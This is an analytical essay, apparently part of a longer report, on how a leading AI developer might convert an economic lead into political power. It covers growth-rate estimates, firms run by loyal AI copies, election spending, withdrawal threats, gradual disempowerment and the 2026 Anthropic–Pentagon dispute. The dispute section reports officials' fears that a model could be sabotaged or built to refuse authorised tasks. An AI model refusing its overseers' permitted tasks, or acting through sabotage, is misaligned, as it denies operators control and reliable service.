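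Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, so he thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world. In a later note, he gave a reason why it more plausibly could. AGI may set off an intelligence explosion driven by better software, with few extra chips, and rivals might not match the company's AI until those improvements had run out. By then, the company would have much better AI than the first AGI and would have had more time to experiment with robots, so its capital might double faster than once a year.

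Even so, Davidson still thought the company would probably not outgrow the rest of the world. In one of the more plausible scenarios he described, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month. Six doublings would turn $250 billion into $16 trillion, which is only 4 per cent of the world's $400 trillion. To pass that total in six months, the company's capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson does expect doubling times to shorten as the technology improves, which could help a lot. If the doubling time started at 2.4 months and gradually halved with every three doublings, nine doublings would take only about nine months.

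Kokotajlo rates the company's chances higher. He imagines it selling drugs, games and software, and spending the income on raw materials, labour and machines until its own industry no longer needs that income. He also thinks there is a chance of between 5 and 50 per cent that superintelligent AI could design and build something as radical as self-replicating nanobots in under three months.

Davidson's main reply was that the company would need help from other firms, which could demand a large share of the proceeds. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and sell its chip-making machines to the follower. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to help build the same machines. Davidson answered that ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output, so even a much more efficient competitor would need months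 to replace them. In a race of only six or nine months, that delay could lose the company the race. If the company could stop anyone else from building comparable AI, ASML would have much less bargaining power, because ASML would have no other buyer to wait for.

### How fast machines could build more machines

The best current estimates of the doubling time come from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. If robots and AI did all the work, growth would depend on how quickly mines, factories and power plants could produce more of themselves. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculated the fastest rate at which they could do so using existing production methods. Binder used US government tables from 2017 that record purchases among about 400 industries, including the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium.

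*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a more technical piece, finds a doubling time of 1.2 years if plants run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and nine months if they never stop. These figures include the cost of robots and computing, and assume that the economy reinvests everything it produces. Robots are a minor expense, since a $30,000 robot that does $260,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks.

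Materials would slow growth only a little. As miners turned to poorer deposits, mining copper and nickel might take two or three times as much equipment per tonne, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Energy would slow growth more. An economy that grew to four times its present size with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. If it replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, its output would take closer to two years to double.

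Construction delays matter more when growth is fast, because a half-built factory ties up capital that could have been producing more capital elsewhere. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. People would also want to consume some of the output, and an economy that reinvested only half would double every 20 months.

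Today's economy would need time to reach such rates, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder estimates that energy production, his preferred measure of the economy's overall size, would take about four years to double after full automation and about two more to double again.

Chip production could slow growth further. One reader argued that it might be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of total capital to limit growth that much. But he assumed that an AI worker would need about as much computing as a human brain, and accepted that costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably.

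These results are discouraging for a company in a nine-month race. Monthly doubling is almost nine times as fast as Binder's faster rate, so it would require new production technology, not just more robots. Davidson and MacAskill discuss how that might happen in three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots without human help, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They also consider the case for output doubling every week. Binder's figures neither support nor rule out the later phases, because he deliberately left out new technology.

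His figures also don't show that larger economies would grow faster. In Binder's model the growth rate depends on production methods, so two automated economies with the same methods grow equally fast, whatever their size. A country can still get ahead by starting earlier. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start would quadruple a country's output relative to the rest of the world, which would raise the American share of world output from 25 to about 57 per cent. A four-month head start, closer to the current gap between the best AI models, would raise it only to about 30 per cent.

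A country could also get ahead by consuming less. In one of Binder's examples, two economies of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the economy that reinvests everything is about twice as large as the other. The pressure to keep up would push both towards reinvesting more, and Binder thinks it would also make it hard for countries to agree to grow slowly.

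Most economists do not expect AI to produce such rapid growth. Clancy and Besiroglu write in *The Great Inflection?* that many doubt AI will greatly speed up economic change, and Binder says economists usually forecast a few extra percentage points of growth at best. In a widely cited analysis, a Nobel laureate estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that the laureate essentially assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. He thinks that forecasting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, which he accepts may be right.

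The disagreement is therefore mostly about the argument's first premise, that AI can take over entire jobs. Binder thinks physical jobs would soon follow cognitive ones, because people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and AI could operate them instead. He also expects the last few tasks to matter less than economists suppose. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is the weak-link formula with f at 95 per cent. But the 20-fold growth depends on those workers being able and willing to do the remaining task, and a company would have to hire them away from everyone else.

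### Could one firm run that much of the economy?

A large firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but firms usually become harder to run as they grow, because managers and staff pursue their own careers, hide their mistakes and compete for budgets. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that AI would remove most of this difficulty. Copies of a single AI that all served the chief executive would share the same goals, so they could ask one another for information and trust the answers.

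Such a firm would also gain from merging with others. Suppose one company has a monopoly on iron ore and another on steel. Each adds its own mark-up, so steel costs more than it should and some buyers who would have paid a fair price go without. If the two merge, the mine can supply the steelworks at cost. Today the difficulty of managing a larger company limits these gains. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not run a whole economy, and expects that some countries might nationalise their industries to try it.

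Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, and added that an AI workforce would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe. If so, replacing human workers with AI would help a firm keep its secrets as well as grow larger.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument compelling but raised several objections. In his experience of large companies, the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, even though he wanted it to succeed. Copies of an AI might have the same problem. Dai replied that the firm could run its divisions almost as separate companies, each with its own accounts, and step in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah pointed out that a division with no outside competitor might be inefficient, and no one would have an alternative to it. He still became more convinced that conflicting goals cause most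 of the trouble in large firms, while Dai remained somewhat unsure.

Knowledge may be harder to centralise than management. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could gather everything that millions of people know about their own work and needs, and that market prices make use of this knowledge without anyone collecting it. AI could weaken his argument, because it could record and process far more local detail than a head office can. A listener to Davidson and MacAskill's podcast suggested that AI could learn what it takes to make a table without consulting the carpenter, but that it would be harder to learn what a customer would pay, since customers gain by pretending to want the table less than they do. A company whose machines mostly built more machines for its own use would have less need to know what customers would pay. Dai also recalls that many Western intellectuals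 once expected central planning to outperform markets, and treats this as a warning about theories like his own.

If several developers have similar AI, each can build a firm of loyal copies, and Dai's argument gives no reason for one of them to outgrow the others. The argument matters most for a company that already has a large lead, because loyal copies would remove one limit on its growth. Such a company would also take a risk that ordinary conglomerates don't, since copies of one AI are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time.

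### Claiming resources in space

No economy can accelerate forever. Once the leader had found all the improvements that technology allows, it would stop growing, and Davidson expects other countries would then catch up. The leader could prevent this by using resources in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so an economy that collected the rest might increase its output a billionfold if it had enough raw materials.

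Suppose a country with 90 per cent of world output also claims 90 per cent of the solar system's energy. Its rivals eventually learn to build everything it can build, but they have only a ninth as much energy. The country has used a temporary lead in technology to gain a permanent lead in resources, even though its share of the energy is no larger than its share of world output.

It would be harder for a country with 60 per cent of world output to claim more than 90 per cent of these resources. It might succeed if the first country to arrive could take everything, a possibility Davidson leaves open. But the other countries, still producing 40 per cent of world output, would have strong reason to resist unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list races for resources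 beyond Earth among the developments that could soon force decisions that are hard to reverse.

Countries without spacecraft might try to buy them. Davidson thinks anyone with enough money could buy the AI and equipment needed to reach space. Kokotajlo expects the leader to sell only its second-best technology, and to refuse even that to anyone who might use it to claim resources the leader wants.

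## How wealth and dependence could become political power

A rich developer could seek political power by spending on lobbying and elections, or by threatening to withdraw AI that others depend on. It might also benefit without planning to if states and firms no longer needed people's work or taxes, because people would then lose one of their main ways of restraining both. So far, AI companies' election spending has gained them little. Others' dependence on its AI could give a developer real leverage, but mostly for small demands. The loss of workers' bargaining power could matter most, though it may help governments more than developers.

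### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) uses a broader count and reports that AI companies, executives and investors donated over $180 million, including money for groups that do not disclose their donors.

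Much of the money went through two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

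The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. But Leading the Future gained little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

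In November, the AI industry's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. AI and cryptocurrency groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, according to White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Crypto groups supplied most of the money, including $64 million for one Senate seat in Ohio.

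These defeats don't prove that the spending had no effect. Groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*), and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Some of the groups' candidates would probably have lost whatever anyone spent.

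High success rates can mislead too, because a committee can improve its record by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups also preferred safe seats in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

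AI companies still spend very little on politics compared with what they earn. Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic takes in $3.53 million in less than half an hour at its third-quarter rate, and $79 million in about ten hours. A developer earning hundreds of billions of dollars in rent could therefore outspend everyone who has tried so far. But Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, so it did not lose for lack of money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

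### What political spending usually buys

The effect of campaign spending is hard to measure because donors give to candidates who already look likely to win. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, Steven Levitt (1994) studied House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so their appeal stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, moved the vote by about a third of a percentage point at most.

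*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, most of them on letters, phone calls and visits to voters. Its best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Persuasion works better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. It also worked in a few cases where a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the opposing campaign worked to identify the voters who objected to it.

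This last exception is bad news for a developer that wants light regulation. In a poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The pollster's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. When most voters feel this way, opponents can attack a candidate for having the industry's support, as Andrews did in South Carolina.

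Money helps donors more after the election. In an earlier experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. When the request described the supporters as donors, senior officials were more than three times as likely to attend. But getting a meeting does not guarantee a favorable vote. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the better-funded side did not reliably win and that the most common outcome was no change in policy.

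Companies can profit from lobbying even if it rarely works. Karam Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that its average return was over 130 per cent. Suppose a law would cost a developer $10 billion. Lobbying that made the law a tenth of a percentage point less likely to pass would be worth $10 million, more than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in half a year.

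Laws tend to stay as they are, which helps a company that wants to stay unregulated. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, notes that billionaires' candidates lost in several states, while California's proposed wealth tax was trailing. But the same tendency would hinder a company that needed new laws to extend its power, and blocking a tax is much easier than running a government.

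In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about fortunes much larger than any in these studies. He estimates that a fortune equal to Rockefeller's share of the economy would be about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already has more. If AI and chip companies together earned about $3 trillion a year, he thinks some people could be worth several trillion dollars. He recommends progressive taxation, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth.

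He also worries that AI companies can gain influence without making donations. Building data centres already accounts for a substantial part of American economic growth, which gives the government a reason to keep these companies happy. He thinks this helps explain why the government resists regulating AI and why technology companies are reluctant to criticise the government. If so, each side depends on the other, and the one that could more easily do without the other has more power.

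### When a threat to withdraw AI would work

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains how trade can produce this kind of power. If a country gains from trade, its partner can threaten to stop trading, but the threat gives the partner power only if stopping would hurt the partner less. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up less than 2 per cent of Germany's imports. Germany could easily have found other suppliers, but Bulgaria could not quickly have found other buyers.

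The same reasoning applies to a firm that rents AI clerks. Suppose that losing them would cost the firm $10 million a month and that switching to another supplier would take three months. The developer could then demand a concession worth up to $30 million. If a rival could replace the clerks within a week, the firm would lose only about $2 million and would refuse any larger concession. The clerks are equally useful in both cases, but the developer has more leverage when the firm would have to manage without them for longer.

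The firm also has to believe the threat. Suppose the developer earns a profit of 4 a month from the firm and would otherwise keep it as a customer for five years. If the developer cuts the firm off and the firm never returns, the developer loses 240 in profit to punish a refusal worth at most 30. Once the firm has refused, the developer would only lose money by carrying out the threat.

A developer's threat to cut off a customer is more credible if it can rent the same chips to someone else the next day, since it then loses almost nothing. A developer that plans to make the same demand of a hundred other customers may also accept a loss on the first so that the rest take it seriously. Or it could lose less by slowing the service or offering only an older model instead of cutting the customer off completely.

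A shortage of compute increases a developer's leverage over its customers. Rivals have no spare chips, so a customer who loses capacity can't switch to one of them within a week, and the developer can sell that capacity to other customers who are waiting for it. Threats to withdraw capacity might therefore work best in the early years of drop-in replacement.

Drop-in AI workers should be easy to replace with another supplier's at first. But after a few years, the first system might hold a lot of information about the firm that nobody had written down, and the human clerks who could have taken over would have found other work or retired. A firm could protect itself by keeping its own records of what the AI learns and by using two suppliers, but it would be paying every month to guard against a disruption that might never happen.

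A government can make a stronger threat than a company if it can order all the developers in its country to withdraw at once. If the US government did this, customers abroad could not switch to another American supplier. They could still run open-weight models, which are only months behind the best proprietary ones and which nobody can take back. A country with plenty of its own data centres would mainly have to accept somewhat worse models, but one that rented all its compute from American companies could lose most of its AI workforce in a day.

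In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which AI companies themselves gain this kind of power. Leading companies would control much of the world's cognitive labour and could deny a country access to it, the equivalent of a national strike. He acknowledges that this depends on how well protected the companies are from competition.

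Carrying out a threat also gives others a reason to become less dependent. After China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan invested in other suppliers and reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. That took most of a decade, so China kept considerable leverage in the meantime. In a 1978 essay, *Beyond Asymmetry*, Hirschman criticised his own book for neglecting such responses. He argued that a dependent country may make escaping its dependence its main goal, while the dominant country has many other concerns.

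### Why leverage may not carry over

Even a credible threat may not get a developer what it wants. The political scientist David Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that a statement about power means little unless it specifies power over whom and over what. Money can buy almost anything in a market, but power in one field is often useless in another. One of his examples was the USS Pueblo, an American ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Planes carrying nuclear weapons helped the United States deter a nuclear attack but could not rescue the ship at short notice.

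A developer that supplies a country's hospitals might get a longer contract, a tax break or permission to build a power station, because granting these would harm the government less than a disruption in supply. Giving up control over its courts or army would be far worse for the government than the disruption, so it would probably accept the disruption instead. It could also use its legal and coercive powers against the company. In the earlier example, the developer can't use a threatened loss of 30 to win a concession that would mean a loss of 1,000 for the customer, even if the customer is certain that the developer would carry out the threat.

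Control of AI labour may convert into political power more easily than most forms of economic power. A supplier of oil or rare earths can interrupt some industries, but a supplier of AI workers might interrupt hospitals, ports, banks and tax offices at the same time. If AI did most of a country's work, refusing the supplier's demands could do more harm than the government could withstand, and Baldwin's argument would be less reassuring. But a developer would have to reach that position without the government finding a second supplier, and governments usually prepare for much smaller dangers.

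Demands can also build up. A government that gives in to five demands worth 20 each has conceded 100, more than it would have conceded at once. If each concession makes it more dependent, for instance by letting the developer run another public service, it may be less able to refuse the sixth. A series of small demands is a more plausible route from dependence to control than a single ultimatum, although it gives the government more time to notice.

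### When governments and firms no longer need workers

Hashim and Irwin report that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, one of the group's largest, after OpenAI's staff objected. Drop-in AI replacements could eliminate this kind of pressure, because Brockman could have ignored the staff's objections if AI systems had been doing their jobs.

Governments depend on workers too. Individual income and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages, provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. Three works from 2025 describe what might happen if that dependence ended, but they differ on who would benefit.

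Like Amodei, Carvalho thinks democracy rests partly on the economy's need for workers. In his scenario, economic and political elites would benefit if productivity and military strength no longer depended on how many people a country had. They would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income for people displaced by AI. He imagines some of them withdrawing into isolated palaces staffed by machines.

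Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* compares a government that depends on AI revenue to one that depends on oil revenue. Governments and companies invest in people's health, education and infrastructure partly because productive people make them richer. Once AI produces the wealth, this incentive disappears, even if nobody in power wants to harm anyone. Companies would first hire fewer junior staff, then replace more senior staff until only a few people at the top remained. Drago and Laine recommend building AI that makes workers more productive, spreading control of it widely and strengthening democratic institutions before the incentive disappears.

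Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the people at the top could lose control. They point out that economies, cultures and states serve human needs partly because they can't function without human participation. As AI replaces workers, writers and officials, these systems could gradually become less responsive to what people want. The effects would also reinforce one another. For example, firms run by AI could use their wealth to influence regulation, and the new rules could then let AI take over more of the economy. No developer has to plan this, and no one necessarily ends up in charge. The paper therefore gives only limited support to the argument that a developer would gain the power other people lose.

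Retired people are a counterexample to all three accounts. They do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. People without jobs could vote for higher taxes on AI and larger public payments. In the November elections, voters still defeated candidates backed by industry money.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks voting might continue but matter less. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she describes an America in which biased AI systems help parties select candidates who approve of what big technology companies are doing. The candidates compete by offering larger payments to a population without jobs, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. People accept this because they are getting richer. Pensioners today can count on working relatives, officials and soldiers to object if a government ignored an election, but a country that ran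 on AI would have fewer such people.

The strongest objection is that almost everyone would lose from this, including many people who are powerful now, so they should want to prevent it. Hadshar accepts this objection but replies that events may move too fast, people may not recognise what is happening, and the winners could pay potential opponents to stay quiet. The polls suggest that Americans already recognise at least part of the danger. Whether they can act on it before they lose their bargaining power depends largely on how quickly AI takes over whole jobs.

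### The comparison with oil states

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many workers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less say in how they are governed. They can also pay for more repression. And oil wealth may not move people into the industrial and service jobs that help them organise. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross reported that oil states had become 50 per cent more likely than other states to be ruled by autocrats.

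Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways. Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy even without oil. They instead compared each country with its own past, using records that went back to 1800 for some. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Venezuela, for instance, became a democracy in 1958 while it was one of the world's largest oil exporters.

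Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that Haber and Menaldo had combined two different periods. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after about 1980. The evidence that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

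Norway was an established democracy when companies found large oil fields there in 1969, and it still is one. It taxes oil profits at 78 per cent and saves much of the money in a public fund, which parliament oversees. So a large income from something other than wages need not destroy good institutions. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and the country could not run without them. Norway therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if a democracy no longer needed its people's labour.

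Even the richest oil autocracies need people to teach, nurse, build and keep order, though in some of them foreign workers do much of this. The comparison with oil may therefore understate the effect of full automation, which would remove that need. It may also overstate the effect of AI income alone, since an oil field stays in one place under one government's control, while several countries can run equally good AI.

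### Whether the developer or the state would gain

Andersen and Ross argue that oil strengthened rulers once their governments, instead of foreign companies, collected the profits. By the same logic, a government would have to tax or own the AI developer before AI income could free it from relying on its citizens.

How much a government could raise by taxing AI rents depends on competition. In the earlier example with a competitive market, the developer earned up to $600 billion a year. A tax at Norway's rate of 78 per cent would raise at most $468 billion of that, less than a tenth of current American federal revenue, which is about $5 trillion. The government would have to raise most of its money elsewhere, perhaps from the many firms and customers that had gained from cheap AI. People who owned nothing would still lose influence, but the government would depend on many taxpayers instead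 of one company.

A tax on a monopolist's rent of up to $9 trillion would raise about $7 trillion, enough to replace every existing federal tax. Citizens would then have little financial leverage over the government, while the developer might have a great deal. It could threaten to move abroad or reduce its investment, though the government could threaten the company in return. In this case, the loss of workers' bargaining power would help the developer only if it could also keep a stronger bargaining position than the government.

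AI companies and governments might also stop being rivals. Carvalho expects security concerns to turn the leading AI companies into public-private partnerships within the security state. The company would get protection from competition and the government would get AI labour and revenue, so neither would need to defeat the other. Citizens would be in a weaker position than under either alone, because they have often relied on governments to restrain companies and on independent companies to limit what governments control.

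## What a state can do to a company it depends on

An AI developer has to keep its offices, bank accounts, staff and data centres in some country, and that country's government can tax or prosecute the company or seize its assets. The main objection to the idea that a company could rise to control a country is that a government that felt threatened would use these powers to stop it. This objection is convincing if the government notices the threat in time and has another supplier, but much weaker if the company has no close rival. A government can also stop the company by taking it over, but that leaves power as concentrated as before.

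### The instruments and how fast they work

A leading developer is more exposed to government pressure than most software companies because it relies on data centres. The largest use as much electricity as a city, so the developer cannot hide them or move them abroad quickly, and a government can cut off their power. The government can also pressure the cloud providers that rent chips to the developer.

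| Instrument | What the company loses | An example of its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement ban | Government customers | Several US agencies dropped Anthropic within hours in February 2026 |
| Export controls | Foreign buyers or foreign parts | In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, effective at once, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge |
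| Compelled production | The choice of whom to serve first | Days or weeks, if a law is already in force |
| Seizure | Control of its property | President Truman took over most American steel mills overnight in April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later |
| New tax | Income | The UK government announced a levy on oil and gas profits in May 2022, and Parliament enacted it seven weeks later |
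| Antitrust | Its structure or business practices | The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ordered remedies, without a break-up, in September 2025 |

How quickly a state can act depends mostly on whether officials already have the legal power to do so. Antitrust is slow because the government has to prove its case in court and then defend the result on appeal. If a company's capital doubled every year, it would have about 30 times as much by the end of a case that lasted as long as Google's. Taxes are faster and can be very high. The top American rate on excess profits reached 95 per cent during the Second World War. But a tax takes a company's income and leaves the same managers in control of its AI, data centres and robots.

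Compelled production suits a company the government cannot do without better than any other tool. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime, but the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. President Biden used the act in October 2023 to make developers report on the training of their largest models, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Using the act to change the terms on which a developer supplies AI would be more ambitious, because the developer might have to retrain its model, whereas a steel mill that gets a priority order only ships its normal product sooner. Officials would also struggle to tell whether the developer's engineers had done their best.

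Nationalisation goes further. American presidents have tried it, though the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for what it takes. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until 1920. Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills in 1952, so the Supreme Court ruled against him. During the seizure, the steel companies' presidents kept running the mills on the government's behalf. A government that seized an AI developer would similarly need its engineers, unless the AI could do their work.

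### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government threatened or used several of these instruments against Anthropic. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor enforce the limits by technical means.

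In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new department-wide platform, the department insisted that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that is true, the dispute was mainly about who should decide how Claude could be used.

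Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

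The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The agency that runs the government's shared AI service suspended Anthropic's models that day, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

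Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising the government. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had it. The government's lawyers instead cited the risk that a future version might be sabotaged. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

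The appeals court in Washington, D.C. dealt with the other law, which defines supply chain risks more broadly. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. On 25 September it ruled for the department by two votes to one. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that the majority did not require any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whichever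 company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing and being designated a threat.

Supporters of the government's position think a supplier should not control lawful military uses of its AI once the military relies on it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping this control, because commanders then can't be sure what the system will do.

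As of early December 2026, the two rulings leave Anthropic excluded from Defense Department work but free to sell to everyone else. Lin blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on doing business with military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a defence bill, pending in July, that would have prohibited officials from designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms.

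### What each side could do to the other

The department could replace Claude because other companies had models about as good. Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that some users preferred OpenAI's. By early October, about seven months after the designation and a month later than planned, the department had stopped using Claude (BBC News Mundo, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the military software company Palantir, said that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael and Sankar both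 had reasons to make the move sound easy, but the department did complete it.

In Hirschman's account of dependence, the side that would lose less from a break has the power. Losing the $200 million contract alone would have done Anthropic little harm, since that is slightly more than one day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The government's leverage came from its power over other companies. Because Anthropic's main cloud providers also sell to the military, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, taken literally, would have forced them to cut Anthropic off, which could have closed the company within days.

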